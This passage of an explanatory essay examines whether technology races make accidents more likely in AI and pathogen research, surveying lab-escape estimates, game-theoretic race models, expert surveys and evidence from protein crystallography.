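# Does competitive racing raise accident risk in biotechnology, AI and other high-risk technologies?

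## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A technology race is a competition in which much of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Laboratories race to publish a discovery, companies to release a product and governments to field a weapon. Scientists, security analysts and philosophers have argued that such races make accidents more likely, because a developer who fears losing will spend less time and money on safety. They make this argument most often about artificial intelligence (AI) and research on dangerous viruses, two fields in which one accident could harm people far from the project that caused it.

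In biology, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama said he wanted to avoid "a kind of arms race phenomenon" in which countries compete in risky research and neglect to reduce the risk (Medical Xpress, 2015). The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles include one on avoiding races, under which developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards" (Conn, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, 2017). Dafoe's essay *AI Governance* (2020) gives the usual form of the argument, that developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to "cut corners".

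This is a claim about cause and effect. It implies that the same project, with the same people and hazard, would be less likely to end in an accident if it had no rival.

### Terms

Two newspapers chasing the same scoop are in a race because the second to print it has little left to sell, while two bakeries on one street compete without racing because a bakery that opens a week late loses only a week's sales.

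An accident is unintended harm from developing, testing or using a technology, as opposed to deliberate misuse. The distinction matters most for dual-use technologies, which can be used for good or harm. Fertiliser, for example, feeds crops but can also be used to make bombs. A race among fertiliser makers might lead to a factory explosion or put explosives within reach of more attackers, but only the factory explosion is relevant to the claim about accident risk.

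The argument also depends on a speed–safety trade-off, meaning that time or money spent on safety slows a project down. If safety work saves time, as when a carpenter measures twice to avoid wasting wood, competitors have no reason to skip it in a race. An external gate is an approval or inspection by an outsider that a project must pass before it continues. For example, a landlord cannot let tenants into a new building until an inspector has approved the wiring, even if a competing building is about to open.

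### Two routes from racing to accidents

A race can make each project less safe. It can also draw in more projects, so that more people handle the hazard, even if all of them are careful. Exposure is the number of projects combined with the time they spend handling the hazard.

A formula separates the two routes. If each of N projects has the same independent probability p of an accident in a given year, the chance that none has an accident is (1−p)^N, so the chance of at least one accident is 1−(1−p)^N.

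Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, applied this formula to laboratories that alter bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between mammals. They estimated p from US records for 2004 to 2010, when four laboratory workers caught infections that went undetected or unreported. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated over those seven years, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so p is about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

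| Laboratories | Yearly accident risk at each | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Ten laboratories carry almost ten times the risk of one, even if all are equally careful. If haste doubles the risk at each laboratory, the total nearly doubles too. Ten laboratories are as safe as one only if each cuts its own risk to a tenth, as in the last row. A race could therefore cause more accidents even if it made every participant more careful.

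Years count the same as laboratories in the formula, so one laboratory working for ten years has the same 2.0% chance of an accident as ten laboratories working for one year. A race therefore adds exposure when rivals duplicate each other's work or when the prize attracts work that nobody would otherwise have done, but not when it only brings the same work forward. Klotz and Sylvester calculated an 18% chance of at least one escape from ten laboratories over ten years. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, cite a later estimate by Klotz of 15.8% over five years for the 14 laboratories that did such work in 2017. They also count 51 laboratories of the highest biosafety level operating worldwide in 2023, with 15 more planned.

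The value of p is much less certain than the arithmetic. Klotz and Sylvester thought 0.2% too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include types of laboratory in which none of the four infections occurred. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, gives two estimates that differ by a factor of more than a million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that a high-containment laboratory starts a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% a year. The virologist Ron Fouchier, starting from the same data and allowing for the special precautions in his own work, expected one such pandemic every 33 billion years. A rival might double the risk, but estimates this far apart can't reveal an effect of that size. Evidence for the exposure route requires only a count of projects. Evidence that a race made each project less safe has to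 come from elsewhere, mostly from the decisions people made.

### What a rival might change, and what pushes back

Writers on the subject have proposed several ways in which a rival could make a single project less safe:

- Developers skip or shorten tests, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.
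- Managers move money and staff from safety to speed, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect to happen to research on keeping advanced AI under control.
- Engineers settle for a design that they can finish by a fixed date, even though a safer one would take longer.
- People who have to deliver on time discount warnings that would stop the work.
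- Rivals keep their work secret, so no team learns from another's near misses.
- Developers and governments make their safety promises conditional on what rivals do, and abandon them when a rival goes ahead.

Formal models offer a reason why sensible people would develop a technology unsafely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) summarises these models as showing that the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer even when it raises the probability of harm. The best-known model is by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

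Several forces work against these pressures. An accident damages a developer's reputation, and a court may make the developer pay for the harm. Requiring developers to pass an external inspection removes the gain from skipping a step, provided that the inspector checks that step and treats every competitor alike. Developers may also fear a shared hazard, a danger that harms every competitor, and often outsiders, whichever project causes it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms facing a common disaster race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can push developers into risks they would prefer to avoid. However, it rejects the idea that competition always reduces safety and calls for evidence from each setting.

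A further objection is that competition can make products safer in ordinary markets, because customers often pay for safety and makers of cars and baby products advertise it. John Havens, of the engineers' association IEEE, made a similar point about AI, telling Conn that companies that take safety standards seriously find ways to build trust. But customers do not always want more safety. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option, only about 2% of its buyers took them.

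The objection works best where the buyer is also the person at risk, but a leaked virus infects people who bought nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes many potential harms from AI as harms to third parties that the product's price doesn't reflect. Competition for customers gives a developer much less reason to prevent such harm, and liability may not provide that reason if nobody can trace the harm to its source. The objection doesn't fully hold even when racers endanger only themselves, because a competitor may accept more personal danger to keep up with the others.

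### The argument over military technology

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, extended the claim to armed forces in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Danzig granted that the United States has strong reasons to seek better technology than its opponents, but argued that superiority is not the same as security. Superior weapons deter attacks but not accidents, because nobody intends an accident. Other countries also soon acquire what one country invents, so a lead in AI or synthetic biology eventually gives powerful technology to governments whose safety standards may be lower and less well funded.

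That argument mainly concerns the exposure route, in which more countries handle the hazard and some handle it badly. It is based on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, and the CNAS report acknowledges that nobody can reliably estimate the resulting risks. Danzig wanted the US military to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and to help its opponents avoid accidents too.

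Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, questioned whether competition in AI is an arms race, as politicians and headline writers call it. Scharre used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormal growth in military spending on both sides, above 10% a year where 4 to 5% is normal. The US spent about $5 billion on defence AI research in 2020, or 0.7% of its defence budget. Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", meaning that the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

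The spending figures are now old, and Scharre did not offer them as reassurance. Armed forces can cut testing short because they believe they are in a race, whatever the figures show. Slow bureaucracies do not prevent this, because they can still rush one step of a long programme. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Scharre also saw incentives not to rush, since commanders want weapons they can trust and control.

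Five years later Rendall and colleagues made the same two judgements about AI that could far outperform people. They think a race to build it would be extremely dangerous, and they find it "far from clear" that the United States and China are in one. In their reading, China's public behaviour does not clearly suggest that it is trying to build such AI first, and American officials have repeatedly loosened controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. They add that talk of a race could push China into one.

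### What AI experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading the others' answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which they defined as a race among AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

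The experts gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6%) if governments and companies added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, their estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk in the study. One participant expected severe harm from "corner-cutting on safety". Another thought that a little coordination would help a lot, since every developer wants to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

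These numbers measure how worried the experts are. They cannot test the causal claim, because the definition given to the experts already included the claim that racing makes unsafe releases more likely. Saeri and colleagues also caution that their participants were AI risk specialists with no forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than their peers.

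### Why a list of accidents proves little

Case histories of accidents in which somebody was in a hurry are selected on the outcome, so they don't show how often similar projects ended safely. This limits their value as evidence, even though they are easy to collect and look like better evidence than opinions.

Suppose that 100 projects produce ten accidents, eight of them in hurried projects. If 80 of the 100 projects were hurried, then 10% of both hurried and unhurried projects had an accident. If only 20 were hurried, then 40% of the hurried projects had an accident, against 2.5% of the others. A list of the ten accidents can't show which of these is true. Similarly, Klotz and Sylvester's four infections could not have given an accident rate without the 2,044 laboratory-years. Inquiries make the problem worse, since investigators look for signs of haste after a disaster but seldom after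 a success. The most useful evidence therefore covers safe projects too, as airline and nuclear records do, or compares similar projects with and without a rival.

Where only a single case is available, four questions help to establish how much it proves:

1. Was there a race?
2. Did the race change a safety decision?
3. Did that decision contribute to the accident?
4. Would the accident have been likely without a rival?

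The crashes of the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft with tilting rotors, are good evidence that haste is dangerous but poor evidence that competition is. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. According to government auditors cited by Scharre, "schedule pressures" led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition around the rotors. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19. Cutting the tests was a safety decision that probably contributed to those deaths. But schedule pressure can come from a rival, a customer, a budget or a political deadline, and here it came from a budget. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and Scharre names no competitor that was about to build such an aircraft first.

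## What models of technology races predict

The Osprey's history can't show how the programme would have gone if a rival had been building the same aircraft. A formal model allows that comparison, because its author can add a rival and keep everything else the same. The result holds only for developers who behave as the author assumed, so the assumptions matter as much as the predictions.

Researchers solve most race models by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. Two shops that open on Sundays are in a Nash equilibrium if either would lose customers by closing alone, even if both owners would prefer a day off.

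### Teams that can trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They noted that the model also fits other races with a large advantage to finishing first. Each team has a capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c−s, finishes first. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4.

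The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1−e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 5, for example, two teams usually differ in capability by more than either could gain by dropping every precaution.

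Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then face the same decision and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, consider what one team would gain and lose by reducing its safety by a tiny amount ε:

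1. The team's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth s(1−e), a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

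Safety can't exceed 1, so teams choose complete safety whenever μ is at least en. Otherwise the probability of a disaster is 1−μ/(en). With μ=1 and e=1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, and the probability of a disaster is 0.50. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the probability is 0.80. An extra rival makes a team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the team's gain from cutting safety stays the same.

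A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it has nobody to beat. Competition therefore causes all the risk in this model.

### How information changes the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information).

With private information, a team of capability x chooses safety s = x/(en−e+1), capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risk. With public information, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s−Δ to overtake, which makes victory worth about s−Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1−e). The runner-up gains by overtaking only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, also capped at 1.

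Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the probability of a disaster:

| Information | Condition | Probability of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | μ < en | 1 − μ/(en) |
| None | μ ≥ en | 0 |
| Private | μ < en−e+1 | 1 − nμ/[(n+1)(en−e+1)] |
| Private | μ ≥ en−e+1 | (en−e+1)^n / [(n+1)μ^n] |
| Public | μ < e | 1 − μ/[e(n+1)] |
| Public | μ ≥ e | 1 − μ/[e(n+1)] + (μ−e)^(n+1) / [e(n+1)μ^n] |

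With μ=1, the formulas give these values:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Without this information, two teams with an enmity of 1 both choose a safety of 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety of x/2, so only a team with the highest possible capability reaches 0.5. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third. If capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead, which also averages one-third. Teams without information plan for a typical race, but a team that learns it is weak or has a rival close behind takes more risk.

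Adding teams raises the risk in most of these cases, but not when information is private and capability matters a lot. With μ=5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks under private information, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. If teams know each other's capabilities, the same increase in teams raises the risk from 9.7% to 21.9%, because the leading team is more likely to have a close rival.

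### Luck, leads and laggards

The highest score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but real research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1+exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when m is 1, and 99% when m is 10.

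More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. When neither state knows its capability, the equilibrium safety is Armstrong and colleagues' value for two teams, μ/(2e), divided by a number. That number falls from 1 towards 0 as luck matters more, so states become more careful.

Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States that learn this may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little influence on who wins. Public information about capabilities is therefore safer than private information in most races.

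The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, illustrates the danger of not knowing a rival's progress. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the US government to delay while physicists did more calculations and tests. The government went ahead, partly because it didn't know how close Germany was to building a bomb. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, not knowing rivals' strength reduces the risk, but the teams correctly judge the range of possible strengths. A government that overestimates its rival loses that protection.

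In the models so far, each competitor makes a single decision. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states repeatedly decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can choose a powerful version or a weaker but safer one. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state behind may catch up.

The danger depends on how far behind the laggard is and how hostile the two states are. A laggard gives up if it has little hope of winning or could live with its opponent's victory. A capable laggard that strongly opposes its opponent's victory will deploy early, because it can win only by cutting corners. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. The risk falls if the laggard catches up.

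This conflicts with the public-information result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader gives up all its safety when the runner-up draws level. Their teams choose only once and the higher score always wins, so a small cut in safety helps most when teams are tied. States that can wait have an alternative to cutting safety when they are level, because either may still win by learning more. A close race is therefore not always the most dangerous. Enmity is a more reliable warning sign, because increasing it never lowers the risk in either model.

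Stafford and colleagues also found that a safer technology can increase the total risk. Suppose a weapon is so likely to malfunction that neither state would deploy it. An engineer then halves the chance of a malfunction, and one state decides to deploy the weapon. The total risk has risen from zero to half the original chance of a malfunction. Past a certain point, further improvements reduce the total risk, and that point comes sooner when the states are more hostile.

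### When unsafe development spreads

People in a new industry often copy whoever is doing well instead of working out an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of AI developers who behave this way. People have since played a version of its game in experiments.

In one model, pairs of developers race through W rounds of work for a large final prize, B, and earn a smaller income in each round. A safe developer pays for precautions and works at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and works at a faster speed, v, but loses everything with probability p. Inspectors sometimes catch unsafe developers, who then lose that round's income. Over time, developers tend to imitate those who earn more.

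If the prize is large and close, the income from single rounds hardly matters, and two comparisons settle the outcome:

- **What is best for all developers.** Two safe developers share the prize after W rounds, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish v times as fast but keep their share only with probability 1−p, so each earns (1−p)vB/(2W). Safety pays better for everyone if p is greater than 1−1/v.
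- **What spreads.** An unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against one opponent of each kind, a safe developer earns a total of B/(2W) and an unsafe one earns (1−p) × 3vB/(2W). Safe development spreads only if p is greater than 1−1/(3v).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, safe development spreads without intervention. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe development spreads even though every developer would be better off if all were safe, so a regulator who enforces safety helps everyone. Below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and leaves the population as a whole better off. Compulsory precautions would then harm developers more than the disasters they prevent.

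Regulation can also be harmful when the prize is far off. Income from each round then matters more than the prize, so most developers work safely rather than risk losing that income. If a setback is unlikely, they are more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in that case, for example by monitoring less.

The model behind these warnings against regulation measures welfare as the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues also examined setbacks that harm several competitors, but still left out harm to people outside the race. The warnings therefore apply to risks that developers bear themselves, such as a failed product, and give little reason to relax the rules for a laboratory whose virus could infect the public.

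Unsafe development spreads against everyone's interest under a wider range of conditions when more than two teams compete in each race. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. However, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe development when a few developers had many competitors and most had only a few. Arranging developers in a regular grid, where all have the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that where some firms have many more competitors than others, regulators could influence the whole industry by concentrating on a minority of firms.

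### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In the models above, a new competitor brings its own capability to the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead examines the effect of the number of firms when the industry's total resources are fixed. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Each divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

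In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to be catastrophic. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, each firm expects to lose rather than gain from the arrival of AGI, but races anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had competed, so the firm may as well try to win.

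The critical number also determines whether extra resources make the race safer. Giving every firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because each firm can then do more safety work as well as move faster, but it raises the risk when there are more. A government that restricts computing power without considering the number of firms could therefore increase the risk.

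### Whether a shared disaster deters

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that competitors might not slow down even if a disaster would be terrible for all of them.

Two players are each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π, and success creates a prize V. The player who deploys first keeps a share 1−S of the prize and the other gets S. Failure costs each player D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are:

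- First player: (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I
- Second player: SπV − (1−π)D

The disaster term, (1−π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is therefore better whenever the prize, V, exceeds I/[(1−2S)π], however large D is. But deployment is worth its risks only if V exceeds [I+(1−π)D]/[(1−S)π], which rises with D. When V is between these two thresholds, players deploy even though they expect a loss. Suppose the winner takes everything (S=0), π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100. Players then race for any prize above 20, although only a prize above 120 would justify the risk. If D doubles to 200, they still race for any prize above 20, but only a prize above 220 would justify the risk.

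A player has more reason to race if it believes that its own work is safer than its rival's. It then gains D(π_self−π_rival) by going first, because it expects to prevent a disaster. If it puts its rival's chance of success at 0.4 in the same example, with D at 100, the smallest prize for which it would race falls from 20 to zero. Such a player deploys sooner the more it fears a disaster. A player who trusted its rival to be more careful would instead have a reason to hold back.

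Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't, so waiting can't prevent the disaster. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack is likely to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose whether to start racing. Mutual restraint is stable in that model if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

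*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that are already developing AI but can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, both firms face a hazard, a probability per unit of time that a disaster will end all their profits.

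The firms can race at full speed or pace, which means deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. When both pace, they advance at a fraction g of full speed. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. If both race, their profits grow at rate α−β. If both pace, their profits grow at only g(α−β), but there is no risk of disaster.

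Both firms can still gain from pacing. A stream of profits that starts at 1, grows at rate h and is discounted at rate r is worth 1/(r−h). A constant hazard λ works like extra discounting, since it is the chance that profits stop. The values for each firm are therefore:

- Pacing: 1/[r − g(α−β)]
- Racing: 1/[r − (α−β) + λ]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β). Here λ is the hazard both firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. In the full model, the hazard rises as the firms move further beyond the safety limit, so λ is an effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising one does.

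A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival's capability keeps growing and reduces its profits. Its sacrifice is (1−g)α, without the relief of a slower rival. This leaves three possibilities, shown here with the general conditions and with numbers for α=2, β=1 and g=0.5:

| Effective hazard | With these numbers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
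| From (1−g)(α−β) to (1−g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1−g)α | Above 1 | Firms do not race permanently |

With a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. If a firm with a small lead slows down for a while but its rival always races, the leader gets 0.340. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring this about if the other is determined to race. If capabilities are already far beyond the safety limit, the firms keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

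Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its latest systems until release can race unseen and build a lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can be sustained only if the rival finds out in less than about 0.61 of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten this delay.

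Fudenberg and Koh's results differ from Tan's because the two models make different assumptions about what a firm can change by waiting. Tan's players face the same chance of disaster whether they go first or second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sets the level of danger for both firms, so slowing down makes the leader safer, at least until its rival catches up. A shared disaster can therefore deter a developer that believes its restraint will lower the risk or persuade its rival to slow down too, but not one that expects its rival to go ahead regardless.

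Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Premature release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

### The prize and the neglected hazard

Racing laboratories go faster than they would under a common rule because they compete for a prize and because they disregard the harm a disaster would do to their rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan estimated how much each reason matters, using a scenario in which three laboratories develop AI from the level of a skilled programmer to that of the best human experts.

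Gan asked how large a reduction in hazard would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule that binds all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.25% a month is enough, because it offsets the cost of receiving the profits later. A racing laboratory demands 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points again come from later profits, and 0.50 arise because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the prize.

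The racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Removing only the prize for speed would lower the chance from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between the two cases. If the laboratories first took the whole hazard into account, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the prize would then close only 39% of the original gap. The two causes reinforce each other, so neither has a single correct share. Averaged over both orders of removing them, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% in a version that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe.

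These percentages illustrate a scenario and don't measure the AI industry. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the pull of the prize so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, which partly explains the prize's large share. The interaction between the two causes is a more useful result than their exact sizes.

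In the same scenario, if only one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise expect competitors to slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment to safety. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small compared with the rest of their business.

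In Stafford and colleagues' model, laboratories respond to better safety research by racing faster, which offsets part of its benefit. When Gan made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 66%. It would have fallen to 63% if the laboratories had not sped up.

If Gan's laboratories published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is consistent with the warning about information in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams learn how strong their rivals are but keep their own advantages. In practice, private research and delays in publication would restore part of the race.

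### If safety did not cost speed

All these models contain some conflict between safety and speed, but their results differ in how much they depend on it.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit, which gives the score c−s. If it reduces progress by k units instead, the score is c−ks. Dividing by k gives c/k−s, which ranks the teams in the same order, so halving k has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams with μ=1 and an enmity of 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of disaster from 0.50 to zero without information, from 0.67 to 0.33 with private information and from 0.67 to 0.42 with public information. If safety doesn't slow progress at all, every team chooses complete safety, regardless of the number of rivals or the level of enmity. The same is true of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, which uses the same score.

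Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result also depends on a conflict between safety and speed. If safety work didn't use money, staff or computing power that could have gone into speed, splitting the industry couldn't shift resources from safety to speed. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that the design with the greatest military advantage may sometimes also be the safest. They claim only that safety and military advantage conflict often enough to be worth studying.

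In Han and colleagues' model, unsafe development can spread against everyone's interest even if it is only 1% faster than safe development. This happens at any probability of a setback between about 0.01 and 0.67, because the faster developer takes the whole prize. If unsafe development is no faster, two competitors finish together and share the prize, and safe development prevails unless the risk is so low that saving the cost of precautions matters more. How much of the reward goes to the winner can therefore matter more than how much time precautions take.

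The models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan instead assume that safety knowledge grows with time, so a developer gains it by waiting. If nobody learns anything useful during a delay, waiting has no benefit, and Gan shows that it can do harm because it prolongs the danger from systems already in use. In that case, laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule. Tan's result depends less on this assumption, because the disaster term cancels whenever a disaster harms both players equally, whether or not safety improves with time.

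The exposure route doesn't require a conflict between safety and speed. Gan allows for it by giving each laboratory its own fixed hazard, so that a new competitor adds danger instead of taking over part of the existing total. In that version, a laboratory may become more cautious as competitors are added, but the total risk still rises with each increase in the number of laboratories from one to five.

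## Measured effects in protein laboratories and an AI race game

Race models assume that people will give up some safety to finish first. This is hard to test on real projects because few fields keep comparable records of how carefully people worked, and projects with many rivals usually differ from others in several ways. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found suitable records in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

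Scientists in this field race to publish because the first team to solve a protein's structure gets more of the credit than the second. Each team has to weigh improving its work against the risk that a rival publishes first. The study measures the quality of the structures rather than accidents, so it can show whether competition makes people less careful, but not whether less careful people cause more accidents.

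### What the Protein Data Bank records

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive in which scientists around the world deposit the structures they solve. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and held nearly 150,000 by 2018. Since the late 1990s most journals and funders have required scientists to deposit their results, so the archive contains almost every solved structure.

Most of these structures come from X-ray crystallography, which has three steps:

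1. The scientist grows crystals of the protein, mostly by trial and error.
2. The scientist passes X-rays through a crystal and records the pattern of spots they make.
3. The scientist builds a model of where the protein's atoms are and adjusts it until it fits the pattern.

Extra time improves the result at the first and last steps. Better crystals give sharper data, and further adjustment gives a model that fits the data more closely. The archive's software calculates or checks several measures of quality, so scientists can't exaggerate how good their work is. Hill and Stein used three:

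- **Resolution** is the finest detail in the X-ray data, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 ångströms the data distinguish individual atoms, while above 4 the positions of individual atoms mean nothing.
- **R-free** measures how badly the model fits the roughly 10% of the data that the scientist set aside while building it. A perfect model scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
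- **Ramachandran outliers** are parts of the protein's backbone with implausible angles, which are usually mistakes in the model.

They combined the three into one index, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a structure 0.7 standard deviations below average is worse than about three-quarters of all structures.

The archive also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure. The time between these dates covers building the model and writing the paper but not growing the crystals, so it is a less reliable measure than the quality index.

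### Predicting which proteins attract rivals

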